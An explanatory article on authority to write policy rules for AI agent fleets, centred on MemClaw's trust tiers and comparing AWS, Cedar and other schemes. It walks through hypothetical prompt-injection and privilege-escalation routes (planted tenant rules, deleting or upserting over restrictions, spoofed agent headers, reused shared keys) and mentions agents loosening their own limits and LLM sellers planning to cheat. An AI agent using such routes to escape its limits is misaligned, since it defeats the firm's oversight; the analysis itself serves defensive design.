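# Who may write the rules for AI agents: trust tiers, organisation-wide policies and privilege escalation

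## What an agent policy is and why its authorship matters

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that takes actions through tools. It can look up an order, send an email, change a file or pay out a refund, acting under its own identity or that of the person it works for. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines agents as systems that can decide and act with limited human supervision to reach complex goals.

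A firm that runs many agents needs a policy, the set of rules that governs what agents may or must do. On a shared software service, each customer organisation has a separate space, called a tenant, where it can sort its agents into named groups, called fleets. A rule's reach is the set of agents it binds, which can be one agent, one fleet or the whole tenant. MemClaw's *Keystones* uses the same three divisions. MemClaw is a product that gives fleets of agents a shared memory and a common store of rules, and the software directory Glama now lists it as Caura.

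A hypothetical firm runs two fleets of agents, one for support and one for finance. A tenant rule, which binds every agent in both fleets, requires a manager's approval for any refund over $500. The support agent answers customers, and it reads and writes records only within the support fleet. The operations agent reads both fleets' records but writes only in its own fleet. The administrator agent reads and writes everywhere. The refund rule comes from MemClaw's *Beyond System Prompts* (2026), and the three agents match the ranks that MemClaw's *Trust Levels* lists as standard, cross-fleet and admin.

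### Permission rules and instruction rules

The firm can write its $500 limit as a permission rule or an instruction rule, and the choice greatly affects how firmly the limit holds.

A permission rule is one that software outside the model enforces by allowing or refusing an action. *Understanding Cedar policies*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business AWS, gives an example written in Cedar, a formal language for access rules. The rule permits a refund through one gateway (a checkpoint that agents' tool calls pass through) if the user is John and the amount is below $500. The language model has no part in this check, so if an agent tries to refund $4,800, the gateway refuses the call however persuasive the customer was.

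An instruction rule is a rule in ordinary language that the model reads and should obey. MemClaw's version begins "Never grant a refund or prorated credit over $500 USD without explicit manager approval", and adds that this holds even if the customer is firm, urgent or long-standing. The addition is meant to prevent a failure that the company says it has seen in several agents in production. A customer asks to cancel, the agent offers to check the retention process, and by the customer's fifth message the agent has refunded $4,800. According to MemClaw, this happens because the latest messages in a conversation outweigh instructions given at the start. This is a vendor's account of a problem its product addresses, and it gives no figures for how often the failure occurs.

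MemClaw calls its mandatory rules keystones and describes their enforcement as deterministic, a word that fits the delivery of the rules much better than obedience to them. When an agent requests its rules, the service looks them up by reach instead of searching for relevant ones, so an oddly phrased customer request cannot cause a miss. The service may cap a long list, however, in which case it sends the rules with the highest weight first. A keystone is still an instruction rule, because it arrives as text in the conversation and no software compares the refund with $500. A model that gave way to a frustrated customer before could do so again.

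In the documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, Anthropic distinguishes permission rules from instructions. Permission rules are "enforced by Claude Code, not by the model", while instructions affect what the model tries to do but not what it can do. Anthropic describes instruction files as "not a hard enforcement layer" and warns that if two instructions contradict each other, the model may pick one arbitrarily.

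Permission rules catch only what their author managed to describe. A Claude Code rule that blocks a shell command matches the command's text, so it can miss the same program invoked in another form. In AWS's refund example, the stated requirement is a limit of "$500 or less", but the Cedar condition requires less than 500, so a refund of exactly $500 fails. Some of what a firm wants is hard to reduce to a check. MemClaw's rule, for example, also tells the agent to offer the customer ways to stay before it grants a refund. A careful firm would probably use a permission rule for the refund limit and an instruction rule for the agent's conduct in the conversation.

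### How a request meets the policy

Access control determines who may do what in a computer system. When an identity requests an action on a resource, a decision point checks the request against the policy, and an enforcement point allows or blocks the action accordingly. The terms "decision point" and "enforcement point" appear in NIST's guide to access control, as quoted by the security vendor Fornetix (2022).

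Suppose the support agent requests a refund of $4,800. The enforcement point holds the call while the decision point examines the agent's identity, the action and the amount. Cedar denies requests by default, so the decision point allows the refund only if at least one rule permits it and no rule forbids it. A policy whose only permit rule covers refunds under $500 therefore blocks this one, even though no rule mentions large refunds. To let managers approve exceptions, the firm could add a second permit rule with a condition such as "only when approval status is approved-by-manager", an example from AWS's *Writing policies in natural language*.

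Sharma and Shah (2026), in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, argue that this entire check belongs outside the model. A language model's reasoning is probabilistic, can be wrong, and is open to manipulation, so the system should treat its output as a proposal and let deterministic software decide whether it takes effect. Their argument is about design and rests on the same reasoning as the older separation between a program and the operating system that grants or denies its requests.

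### Acting under a rule and writing it

The decision point takes the policy as given, so it matters a great deal who may change it. In a hospital example from *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations*, a draft of the NIST guide, Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2013) describe an administrator, or the owner of the records, writing a rule that all nurse practitioners in cardiology can view the records of heart patients. The rule gives a nurse practitioner the right to view those records, but not to alter the rule itself. The right to create, change or delete a policy is separate, and is called authoring authority.

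Real systems separate writing rules from using them. In an example system that NIST built with commercial partners, the policy administration point, where administrators manage rules, is separate from the decision and enforcement points. At AWS, creating a policy is a command sent to the policy engine, while paying a refund is a tool call through the gateway. MemClaw gives agents one tool for reading rules and another for writing them.

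The separation matters because an agent that may write the policy can indirectly obtain whatever the policy can grant. Suppose the administrator agent has no permission to pay refunds but may edit the Cedar policy without restriction. It adds a rule that permits refunds of any size and names itself as the user, then requests a refund of $4,800. The decision point finds a matching rule and the enforcement point lets the call through, so both have worked correctly. In Cedar, a forbid rule always overrides a permission, so the new rule is not enough if another rule forbids the refund. But an agent that may also delete rules can delete the forbid rule first.

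Rewriting a policy can give an agent only the permissions that the policy can grant. If a firm's bank rejects every refund above $10,000, changing the firm's policy will not get a larger one paid.

Anyone who can write policies can also take away access. AWS publishes a one-line emergency rule that forbids every user from taking any action on any resource. The rule overrides all permissions and stops all tool calls on the gateway. An agent able to write that line could halt both of the firm's fleets.

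The gain from writing instruction rules is less direct, because they grant no access themselves and only affect what the agents that read them do. If the support agent could write an instruction for the whole tenant, it could tell the finance agents to treat any refund marked urgent as already approved. The finance agents would then use their own permissions to issue those refunds, without any change to the support agent's permissions.

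In security, privilege escalation means gaining rights that one was not meant to have. MITRE's *Privilege Escalation*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of security terms, defines it as the techniques an adversary uses to gain higher-level permissions on a system or network. An agent can also escalate its privileges without an adversary, by widening its own permissions to finish a task its user gave it.

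An adversary is likely to attack an agent through prompt injection, which means planting text in material the agent reads, such as a customer's email or a web page. The agent then follows the text as if it were an instruction. *TRiSM for Agentic AI* (Raza, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025), a review of security in multi-agent systems, also reports research on "prompt infection", in which a malicious prompt spreads from one agent to the next like a computer virus.

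### Why firms let agents write rules at all

For these reasons, a firm might let only people write the rules. The arguments for involving agents come mostly from product documentation and vendors' claims, and concern speed, scale and learning from failures.

Speed is the most obvious advantage of generating rules automatically. Cedar has a formal syntax that takes time to learn, and AWS offers a service that turns an English sentence into a Cedar rule. But AWS warns that a phrase such as "when the amount is reasonable" is too vague to convert, and it expects users to check that the generated rule matches what they meant.

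The number of agents is a reason too. MemClaw advertises that one customer, the trading company eToro, has more than 300 agents. People can write rules by hand for three agents, but doing so for 300 whose tools and tasks keep changing is a job in itself. Booth and colleagues expect the scale and range of agents' actions to grow steeply, and they leave open the question of whether authorisation policies could update themselves when, for instance, an agent gains access to new tools. The project's public page, NIST's *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists the project as soliciting comments.

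Rules can also come from an agent's mistakes. Anthropic advises users to add a line to Claude Code's instruction file when the agent makes the same mistake a second time. The agent also writes notes for later sessions from the corrections it receives, and it can draft the instruction file after examining a project. An agent that has just failed has the details at hand, so it is convenient to have it write the rule that would have prevented the failure. MemClaw lets even its standard agents write rules that bind only themselves, and calls this "lightweight self-improvement". Neither company offers measurements of whether agents perform better under rules they wrote.

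These arrangements differ in how much authority they give agents. When Claude Code audits a project's instruction files, it proposes edits and changes nothing until the user asks it to. Limiting an agent to proposals gives it no authority to write rules but keeps most of the speed benefit. By contrast, a MemClaw agent of sufficient rank can put a rule into force with a single tool call.

### The two basic dangers

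The simpler danger is that an agent loosens its own limits. The support agent runs into the $500 rule several times a day, and each time a customer leaves unhappy and a task stays unfinished. If the agent may edit the rule, raising the limit to $5,000 solves the problem the agent sees. Nobody has attacked the system, and the edit may even look like a lesson learned from failure. The agent uses the same tool to write rules that improve its work and rules that remove a safeguard, and a system that checks only who is writing, and for whom, cannot distinguish between them. Agents have changed their own restrictions in recorded cases.

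The other danger is that a compromised agent plants a rule that binds all the others. For example, an attacker could email the support address with a hidden instruction to record a new tenant rule that refunds to a certain account need no approval. The support agent reads the email and calls the rule-writing tool. If the system accepts the call, every agent in both fleets receives the rule at the start of its next session.

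An attacker gains a good deal more from planting a rule than from sending the original email. The email reached one agent once, as a message from a stranger, while the rule keeps reaching every agent in the tenant, with the firm's authority, until somebody deletes it. In MemClaw, the model is given a tool description in which keystones are mandatory and override conflicting user instructions, so an employee who tells a finance agent to stop such refunds would be contradicting what looks to the model like company policy. MemClaw cites this attack as its reason for checking an agent's rank against the reach of the rule before accepting the rule.

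## Matching an agent's trust tier to the reach of the rule it writes

An agent's trust tier is a recorded rank that determines which operations the agent may perform, including which rules it may write. MemClaw stores the tier as a whole number from 0 to 3 and compares it with a threshold on every call. Its documentation gives the exact threshold for each kind of rule, which makes it a good example. The whole engine became open source in May (MemClaw, 2026), so a firm can read and test the check itself. According to Caura's *Memclaw*, the old tool names still work under the product's new name.

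### The four tiers

MemClaw defines the tiers mainly by what an agent may do with ordinary memories, the notes that agents store and search. The last column of this table shows which rules each tier may write, as described in a separate part of the documentation.

| Tier | Reads memories in | Writes memories in | May write rules for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, restricted | no fleet | no fleet | nobody |
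| 1, standard | its own fleet | its own fleet | itself |
| 2, cross-fleet | every fleet | its own fleet | any agent, any fleet, the tenant |
| 3, admin | every fleet | every fleet, and can delete memories | any agent, any fleet, the tenant |

In the hypothetical firm, the support agent is in tier 1, the operations agent in tier 2 and the administrator agent in tier 3. New agents start in tier 1 unless the firm chooses otherwise. Tier 0 is for temporarily switching an agent off, although it is unclear how much it blocks. In the list of tiers, it has no read or write access, but MemClaw calls it read-only in its guide to agent credentials. Either way, an agent in tier 0 can still fetch its mandatory rules, because agents in every tier can read them.

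Each of these mandatory rules, or keystones, has an identifier, a title, a text, a reach and a weight. An agent should obey all of its keystones whatever their weight. MemClaw's documentation lists no author field for keystones, which matters when an agent asks to delete one.

### The check, step by step

MemClaw works out the required tier afresh for each call, from the reach of the rule and the agent it targets. An agent needs tier 1 to write a rule about itself. For a rule about another agent, a fleet or the whole tenant, it needs tier 2. Written as an algorithm, the check looks like this:

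```
may_write_rule(caller, operation, reach, target):
    if the request carries the administrator key:
        allow
    if operation is "delete":
        reach, target = reach and target of the stored rule
    if reach is "agent" and target is caller:
        required = 1
    else:
        required = 2
    if tier(caller) >= required:
        allow
    else:
        refuse
```

The `agent_id` field in a request names the rule's target, which is easy to confuse with the caller. MemClaw identifies the caller by its API key. If it trusted a name in the request instead, the support agent could claim to be the administrator agent. According to the project description on Glama, a request for an agent-level rule that leaves out the target needs tier 2, so an agent cannot lower the threshold by omitting the field.

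Suppose the support agent has twice promised customers a refund date that the bank could not meet. It writes itself a rule to quote five working days. The rule applies only to the agent that wrote it, so the required tier is 1 and the service accepts the rule.

Later the support agent reads the email with the hidden instruction and tries to record the attacker's tenant rule. The service refuses because the rule requires tier 2 and the agent has tier 1. MemClaw's *Governed memory* shows the same refusal when a tier-1 agent called quickstart tries to write a fleet-wide rule and gets a "forbidden" error that includes its tier and the tier it needed.

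The operations agent, which belongs to the finance fleet, writes a tenant rule that every refund must carry an invoice number. The rule requires tier 2, which the agent has, so the service accepts it. The support fleet now has to follow a rule from an agent that is not allowed to write even an ordinary note in the support fleet's memory.

A keystone is an instruction rule, but a permission rule controls who may write one. MemClaw's *Governance* places that check on the server, outside the model, so the support agent's call fails no matter how completely the email has fooled the agent.

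The check still lets a compromised tier-1 agent write a rule about itself. If the email asks for a rule that binds only the support agent, the request passes. If the firm runs fifty copies of that agent under one identity, the rule binds all fifty. It binds no other agent, though, and a gateway that enforces the $500 limit would still block large payments.

### The trouble with a single scale

The operations agent's tenant rule passed because the same tier lets an agent read across fleets and write rules for all of them. MemClaw explains that it reused an existing threshold, since agents already needed tier 2 to list memories, view statistics, draw insights and report outcomes across fleets. Most of those operations let an agent see more, while a tenant rule changes what every other agent is supposed to do.

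The firm therefore cannot let an agent read everything without also letting it write rules. Suppose it wants an agent to compile a weekly report on both fleets. The agent has no reason to set policy, but it needs tier 2 to read everything, and tier 2 also lets it write rules that bind the whole tenant.

The combination also gives an attacker a way around the check. The support agent cannot write a tenant rule, but it can save the email's text as an ordinary memory and mark it as visible across fleets. The operations agent may find that memory while preparing a report. If it follows the planted instruction, it writes the tenant rule itself, and the check passes because the caller has tier 2. This attack is hypothetical, inferred from the documented permissions rather than from an incident. Wide reading is risky to combine with wide rule-writing because an agent that reads every fleet's memories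 encounters more planted text than one that reads a single fleet. MemClaw's scale therefore gives tenant-wide authority to the agents most exposed to planted text.

Several other results look odd when the rule-writing column stands beside the rest of the table:

- MemClaw lists deleting memories only under tier 3, but a tier-2 agent can delete a mandatory rule that binds the whole tenant.
- The documented check does not consider the target's tier, so the operations agent may write a rule that binds the administrator agent.
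- It does not consider the caller's fleet either, so an agent in finance may write rules for support.
- Tier 3 adds nothing to an agent's power to write rules. A firm that wants only its administrator agent to set tenant rules has to keep every other agent in tier 1 and give up cross-fleet reading.

The same confusion may appear in MemClaw's own naming. It calls the author of its tenant-wide refund rule a "trust-2 admin agent", although admin is the name of tier 3.

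Raising the threshold for tenant rules to tier 3 would fix the case of the reporting agent, but a single scale would still limit which rights a firm can combine, because each tier adds rights to those of the tier below. Take the rights to read across fleets and to write tenant rules. A firm may want an agent with neither, an agent with both, a reporting agent that only reads, or a compliance agent that only writes rules and has no need to see financial records. A single scale can offer at most three of these four combinations, and MemClaw offers two because it attaches both rights to the same tier. With n separate rights, a single scale can offer at most n + 1 of the 2^n possible combinations.

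The simple design still has advantages, since one number per agent is easy to inspect and a refused agent gets a self-explanatory error. Operators promote agents to tier 2 deliberately, so a small firm with a handful of agents could be careful about which ones it promotes. The case for the design weakens as the number of agents grows, because each new reporting or monitoring agent can also write tenant rules, though nobody really wanted it to.

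MemClaw already separates the right to read from the right to write at the tenant boundary. Organisations with several tenants can give an agent a credential that lets it read from all of them. This wider access is "read-only by construction". The agent can still write only in its home tenant, and MemClaw checks the target of every write separately. The suggested use is an agent that summarises activity across the organisation, much like the weekly report. The same separation inside the tenant would let the operations agent read both fleets without being able to write rules for them.

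A firm could also set an agent's autonomy separately for each class of action instead of giving the agent one rank, as the Python package *keel trust* does. The package counts only outcomes that someone outside the agent has verified, and it uses a lower confidence bound on the agent's success rate, so an agent with a short record gets little autonomy. A one-sided 95% lower bound, for example, is about 86% after 20 successes in 20 attempts and about 98.5% after 200 in 200. An agent that has paid hundreds of refunds correctly would gain more autonomy over refunds but not over anything else. The method would probably work less well for rule-writing than for refunds, because agents rarely write tenant rules and it can take months to find out whether a rule was good.

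### Deletions

MemClaw applies the same thresholds to deleting a rule as to writing one. To compute the tier required for a deletion, it reads the rule's reach and target from the stored rule, not from the request. Otherwise, the support agent could ask to delete the tenant's $500 rule and lower the required tier by describing it as a rule about itself.

However, a rule's stored reach and target do not show who wrote it. Suppose the support agent has issued several doubtful refunds, and the administrator agent responds with a rule that applies only to the support agent and forbids further refunds until a person has reviewed yesterday's. The support agent then asks to delete that rule. Because the rule reaches one agent and that agent is the caller, deleting it requires only tier 1, which the support agent has. Going by the documentation, the service would delete the rule.

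If the code works as documented, the agent-level keystone is a poor way to restrain a tier-1 agent, because that agent can remove it. The code may include an authorship check that the documentation omits. MemClaw names the two files to look in, `trust_utils.py` and `routes/keystones.py`. A practical test would take only a few minutes and would involve one agent writing a rule about another, which then tries to delete it. MemClaw offers a short test script, but by its description the script confirms that the service refuses an unauthorised attempt and does not cover this case.

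Until a firm has run such a test, it could give the restriction a wider reach by writing it as a fleet rule, "the support agent must not issue refunds". Deleting a fleet rule requires tier 2, so the support agent could not remove it. The drawback is that every agent in the fleet receives a rule that concerns only one of them.

### Updates

MemClaw creates and edits keystones with the same operation, called an upsert. An agent submits a rule under an identifier, and the service replaces the existing rule with that identifier or creates one if none exists.

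When one rule replaces another, the two may have different reach. MemClaw's example refund rule, identified as `refund-over-500-requires-manager`, binds the whole tenant, and any agent can read the rules and learn that identifier. Suppose the support agent submits a harmless rule about itself under the same identifier. If the service checks only the new rule, it requires only tier 1, because the agent is writing about itself. The service then replaces the tenant rule with a private one, and both fleets lose their refund limit, even though the support agent could not have deleted it directly.

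The documentation does not make clear whether MemClaw is vulnerable to this. It describes the threshold for an upsert only in terms of the target, and mentions fetching the stored rule only for deletions. A deletion request identifies a rule only by its tenant and identifier, which suggests that two rules in one tenant cannot share an identifier. But the service may well compare the old and new rules before replacing anything, or refuse to change a rule's reach. As with deletions, a firm can find out by trying it on a test tenant.

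Whatever MemClaw's code does, a safe check has to judge an update by both the rule's old reach and its new one. The required tier is the higher of the tiers needed for the old and new versions. The same check also covers creating and deleting rules if the missing version counts as tier 0. Under this check, replacing the tenant rule requires tier 2, because the old rule did, so the service refuses the support agent.

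### Recording who wrote the rule

Judging both rules by their reach still leaves the support agent free to delete the administrator's restriction, since that rule concerns only the support agent. To prevent this, the service must store the author's tier with each rule and include it in the comparison:

```
required = max( tier the old rule's reach needs,
                tier the new rule's reach needs,
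                tier of the old rule's author )
```

The administrator agent has tier 3, so deleting the restriction it wrote now requires tier 3, and the support agent's request fails. The support agent can still edit or delete the rule about quoting five working days, because it wrote that rule itself at tier 1. The operations agent may still write tenant rules, but it can no longer delete those that the administrator agent wrote. The firm could also give rules written by people a rank of 4, which no agent holds, so that no agent could change them under this check.

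The extra record creates some maintenance work. A restriction written by an administrator agent stays in force after that agent is retired, until somebody of equal or higher rank removes it. If the firm finds that an agent was compromised and demotes it from tier 3 to tier 0, the service could rank the agent's existing rules by its tier when it wrote them or by its tier now. Using the current tier would let low-ranking agents delete every rule the demoted agent wrote, including the sensible ones. Using the tier at the time of writing seems safer, with a person reviewing the suspect rules.

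MemClaw logs each edit to a keystone along with the agent that made it, so it already collects most of the information needed. The log helps someone investigate a deletion afterwards, but the documented check does not consult it beforehand. *Memory Security & Trust*, the documentation for a Python library, describes a gateway between agents and their shared memory that takes authorship into account when deciding whether to allow a change. The gateway attaches the writer's identity and the origin of the information to each entry, rather than letting the agent supply them, and it requires authorisation before one agent corrects another's entry.

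### The administrator key

None of these refinements applies to a request that carries MemClaw's administrator key, because MemClaw skips the trust check for anyone who holds that key, whatever their tier. The key is separate from tier 3, and without the key the administrator agent still has to pass the check.

Some such bypass is hard to avoid, because somebody would need a way to repair the system if a bad rule or a mistaken demotion locked every agent out. MemClaw requires the key in production for self-hosted installations, and operators set it in an environment file on the server. A coding agent with command-line access to that server might be able to read the file, and would then hold more authority over the firm's rules than the administrator agent does. Firms should therefore keep the key off any machine where an agent can run commands.

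### Advice that bypasses the check

MemClaw also lets agents influence each other through texts that are not keystones and do not go through the keystone check. One such text is a skill, a written procedure that other agents can search for and follow. According to MemClaw, any agent in the tenant can publish a skill and any agent can retrieve it. A compromised support agent that cannot write a tenant rule could still publish a procedure for urgent refunds that includes skipping the approval. Other agents would see it only if their search returned it, and it would appear as advice, without the mandatory label. The skill could also name a false owner, because MemClaw's sample skill has an owner field, and the service stores whatever the author puts there and returns it unchanged.

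An optional feature called Skill Factory closes much of this gap. When it is on, a skill written by an agent waits in a queue, where automated tests and a content scan help decide whether it can go live, and an operator can approve, edit or reject it. The feature is off by default, according to the project description on Glama. The description mentions no such queue for keystones, which take effect as soon as an agent of sufficient rank writes them. A firm that turns on Skill Factory therefore has a stricter process for skills, which are optional advice, than for keystones, which are mandatory rules.

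MemClaw may also automatically generate a memory of the type "rule" when an agent reports that it acted on a memory and failed, to prevent a repeat. Like skills, these memories are advice that agents find by searching. A false report of failure could still plant misleading advice, so a firm should not assume that everything resembling a rule has passed the tier check.

### Other schemes that sort rules by reach

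CapiscIO's *Policy Scoping* describes a product with nearly the same three levels of reach: the organisation, a named group of agents, and the single agent. But its six trust levels measure how thoroughly an agent's identity has been verified. They run from no requirement, through a key that the agent signed itself, to checks on the agent's domain and organisation, and finally an extended validation. A high level is little evidence that the agent should write policy, since an agent with a thoroughly verified identity can still fall for a prompt injection.

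Whether a firm can safely let agents write their own rules depends partly on whether a narrow rule can override a wider one. In CapiscIO, the narrowest policy determines the minimum trust level, so a policy for one agent can set a lower minimum than the organisation's. CapiscIO describes its policies as configuration for controlling agents and gives no procedure for an agent to write one. If it adopted MemClaw's rule that any standard agent may write rules about itself, the lowest-ranking authors could lower the organisation's minimum for themselves. MemClaw's self-written rules are less dangerous in this respect because the service delivers them alongside the wider rules and tells the agent to obey them all.

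Aragora, a system designed to improve itself over time, keeps its most important rules in a top layer of cryptographically signed rules that no agent can change, whatever its rank. Agents can amend the policies in the layer below, under constraints. A digital signature stops matching if anyone alters the text, so an agent without the signing key cannot rewrite a signed rule without detection. In the hypothetical firm, putting the $500 limit in the signed layer would protect it even from the administrator agent, whereas MemClaw's check lets every agent from tier 2 upwards edit or delete it.

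*Trust-Engine*, the documentation for a package that controls what agents may do with code, separates an agent's tier from the list of repositories it may touch. An agent called Clotho has the middle tier, "verified", and may push changes only to the two repositories on its list. The package ranks agents by their actions on code and has no provision for rule-writing. But a firm that keeps each fleet's policies in a separate repository could let an agent change the support fleet's rules and not the finance fleet's by listing only the support repository.

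Besides "allow" and "refuse", the package can return "needs approval", which MemClaw's check cannot. It returns this when Clotho asks to merge a change into one of its own repositories. The same result would suit the operations agent's rule about invoice numbers. The agent has seen both fleets' records and may well have spotted a real problem, so refusing the rule outright would waste what it learned. Requiring approval would let a person read the proposal before it binds every agent in the firm.

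## How an agent receives its tier and proves it

A tier check protects the policy only if the recorded tier is sensible and the caller is the agent it claims to be. An agent receives its first tier at registration, and a person or a scoring program can raise or lower it later.

### The starting tier

MemClaw registers agents in two ways. In the method recommended for production, an operator makes a single call that creates the agent's record, sets its tier and fleet, and returns a credential for it. In the older method, the agent connects with a key that the whole tenant shares, and MemClaw registers the agent when it first writes a memory. The fleet named in that first write becomes the agent's home fleet.

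Agents that register by the older method start in tier 1, unless the firm turns on an approval setting that starts them in tier 0. Agents in tier 0 can't search or write memories until an operator promotes them. Without that setting, a new agent can write rules for itself before anyone has reviewed the agent.

### Who may set tiers

A person with the administrator role can change an agent's tier from MemClaw's dashboard. A program can also do it with the right key, but it is unclear which key that is. MemClaw's description of the tiers uses the administrator key, while the examples in its *Per-agent keys (no plugin)* use the tenant's shared key, both to promote an agent and to create one with a chosen tier. If those examples work as written, anyone with the shared key can create an agent in tier 3 and act through it. MemClaw's setup guide for Claude Code puts a shared key in a file at the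 root of the project, where the coding agent could probably read it, though the guide recommends a separate key per agent in production.

Whoever assigns tiers must rank above every tier they can assign. Suppose the operations agent, in tier 2, could assign tier 3. It could promote itself or, if the system blocked that, promote another agent and have it do the work. Either way, the operations agent would effectively have tier 3 authority, even if its record still listed tier 2.

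No agent should be able to assign the top tier, even if it holds that tier itself. If the administrator agent could make other agents administrators, a compromised one could create a second administrator, which could restore the first after the firm noticed and demoted it. The top tier therefore has to come from a person or from a key that no agent holds.

The same reasoning applies to software that computes tiers. A scoring program that can assign the top tier has more authority than any agent it rates, and so does anyone who can edit the table where it stores the scores.

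### Promotion by score

AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes a design in which agents earn permissions through their track record. The post is undated, appears on a vendor's blog, and includes no measurements of how well the design works.

The scoring engine gives each agent a score from 0 to 100 based on its last 50 actions. Accuracy counts for 25%, efficiency for 15%, and safety, consistency and compliance for 20% each. An agent that scored 0 on safety and 100 on everything else would still average 80, enough for the second-highest tier. AWS therefore adds a separate minimum for safety but doesn't suggest a value.

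The score then determines the tier. To enter a tier, an agent needs a score at least 5 points above the bottom of that tier's range. This table lists the entry scores.

| Tier | Range | Entry score | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probation | 0–40 | none | read and list |
| Supervised | 41–70 | 46 | also write, with human approval for high-risk actions |
| Trusted | 71–90 | 76 | execute and modify, with review of anomalies |
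| Autonomous | 91–100 | 96 | everything, with an audit afterwards |

Every new agent starts on probation, however well it did in tests. To be promoted, it must stay above the entry score for the whole 50-action window. A safety failure or a detected prompt injection leads to immediate demotion. The 5-point gap keeps an agent near a boundary from switching back and forth between tiers.

Before each action, code in the agent's own process looks for known injection phrases, credentials in the tool's arguments and destructive operations. AWS treats these checks as a quick first filter and relies on the gateway, outside the agent, for enforcement. For an agent on probation, a Cedar forbid rule at the gateway blocks tools that write, execute or delete. Promotion removes that rule so broader permits take effect, and demotion restores it. The gateway also hides tools that the tier always forbids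 from the agent's tool list. AWS's *Policy authoring guide* now uses Dogwood, an open-source language that accepts every valid Cedar rule, so the forbid rule still works.

In this design, promoting an agent therefore means changing the policy, so an agent that can delete forbid rules at the gateway can promote itself without improving its score.

After each action, the system scores the outcome and stores what it needs to reverse a mistake. Operators can lower the score by rejecting proposed actions. If they reject 30%, the safety score cannot exceed 70, so an otherwise perfect agent would score 94 overall, too low to enter the autonomous tier. The system also inserts test cases with known correct behaviour into the agent's normal traffic.

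A change to an agent's prompt, configuration or tools triggers new tests, and one unauthorised tool call in an adversarial test blocks the release. AWS does not mention returning a changed agent to probation, so a new version that passes seems to keep the tier the previous version earned.

Other designs also promote slowly and demote quickly, but their numbers differ widely. *AgentCap* (2026) starts agents at 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each anomaly multiplies the score by 0.7, and each normal outcome closes 1% of the remaining gap to 1. Three anomalies in a row lower a new agent's score to 0.560, then 0.392, then 0.274. The agent loses the right to write after the second and goes into a sandbox, an isolated environment, after the third. The number of anomalies needed to trigger the sandbox ranged from 1 to 10 across the 23 settings tested.

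*SAFEFLOW* (2025) promotes an agent only when its estimated probability of acting responsibly passes a threshold such as 0.98. If the estimate starts with no evidence either way (a uniform prior), an agent needs 49 good outcomes in a row to pass 0.98, or 98 in total if it has one failure on record.

Numeric scores look more precise than the evidence behind them. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) computes a score as 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk, and says that the weights are design values that nobody has calibrated against real agents. Sharma and Shah propose replacing scores with a few named states, such as normal, restricted and quarantined, and fixed triggers for moving between them. An operator learns more from seeing that an agent is in quarantine after repeated refusals than from seeing a score of 74.

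### Whether good routine work is evidence for rule-writing

Suppose the support agent has handled 2,000 refunds without an error. Writing a rule for the tenant would require a different skill, foreseeing how other agents will apply the rule in cases the support agent has never handled. *keel trust* already keeps a separate record for each class of action, and *AgentReputation* (2026) requires this separation so that an agent good at debugging does not appear reliable at security auditing. Similarly, *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) points out that an agent that delegates work may be able and permitted to do a task itself without knowing enough to judge whether other agents can be trusted with it.

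AWS's score does not measure anything close to rule-writing. An agent could score 100 for accuracy, compliance and efficiency without ever writing a rule. Writing its first rule might even lower its consistency score, because that tool call would differ from its usual ones.

A tenant rule also carries more risk than a $40 refund. *SoK* (2025), a review of trust and authorisation in agent systems, measures an action's risk by the largest of three quantities: the confidentiality of the data, the difficulty of undoing the action, and the spread of its effects. The refund is low on all three, but the tenant rule's effects spread widely.

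An agent could also earn its score strategically. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a party deciding whether to trust another whose motives it does not know. In these models, the other party benefits from building a reputation through reliable service and, in some situations, from later exploiting it. Permission to write rules would give an agent a good opportunity to exploit its reputation.

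*Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) defines oscillation as building up a reputation and then exploiting it, possibly repeatedly. *AgentCap*'s default values allow some of this. After one anomaly, an agent needs 79 normal outcomes to climb from 0.560 back to 0.8. An agent that misbehaved once in every 80 actions would therefore never lose its right to write, even if the system caught it every time.

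Some evidence suggests that language models generate such strategies unprompted. In a simulated market where buyers relied on reputation alone, *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) found that every seller planned to cheat as the market neared its end, without being told to. Value imbalance, which usually means building a record on cheap sales and cheating on expensive ones, had a detection rate of 23.2%. But the experiment measured the sellers' intentions, and sellers have a motive that a firm's support agent lacks. An attacker who controls the support agent does have such a motive and can wait before acting on it.

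A firm has good reason to deny an agent with a poor record the right to write rules, but a good record is only weak evidence for granting it. The firm could require a minimum score, then have a person decide after reviewing rules the agent has proposed.

### Demotion and fresh identities

MemClaw checks an agent's tier on every call, so a demotion takes effect at the agent's next request, but work the agent has already started may continue. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes orphaned instances, which are agents that keep running after someone shuts down the supervisor that delegated work to them. To prevent this, *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes immediately cancelling active credentials along the whole chain of delegation if an agent's reputation suddenly drops.

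A demoted agent might also return under another name, which reputation researchers call whitewashing. *Tempting the Agent* (2026), an economic analysis of markets for AI agents, draws on earlier findings that reputation is less effective at disciplining agents when new identities are easy to obtain. It proposes adding financial penalties, but these would have little effect on agents inside one firm. *ReDS* (2012), a design for peer-to-peer networks, offers a simpler defence. It gives newcomers the lowest score that a misbehaving member would reach, so members gain nothing by starting over.

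AWS meets this condition because new agents start in the lowest tier. *AgentCap*, with its starting score of 0.8, would need some other protection against new identities. MemClaw's default doesn't meet the condition either. If the firm demotes the support agent to tier 0 but the agent still holds the tenant's shared key, it could write a memory under a new name and start again in tier 1. The approval setting would prevent this, as would giving the agent only its own credential, which the firm can revoke.

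### Proving who is calling

A credential shows which agent is calling, but not how it has behaved. *AGTP-TRUST* (2026), an individual proposal with no standing as an internet standard, defines tiers for identity verification separately from behavioural scores.

How an agent proves its identity to MemClaw depends on how a firm runs the product. In standalone mode, which MemClaw describes as "no auth, single tenant", the client puts the agent's name in a request header called `X-Agent-ID`, and the service looks up the tier of the agent named there. In MemClaw's demonstration, the service refuses a fleet-wide rule from an agent called quickstart, which sends the same key as backend-dev, a tier-2 agent. Quickstart could get the rule accepted by putting backend-dev in the header, because the service would then check backend-dev's tier.

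MemClaw recommends this mode only for laptops and trusted networks. That is reasonable for one person trying out the product, but a trusted network can still contain an agent that has just read a malicious email.

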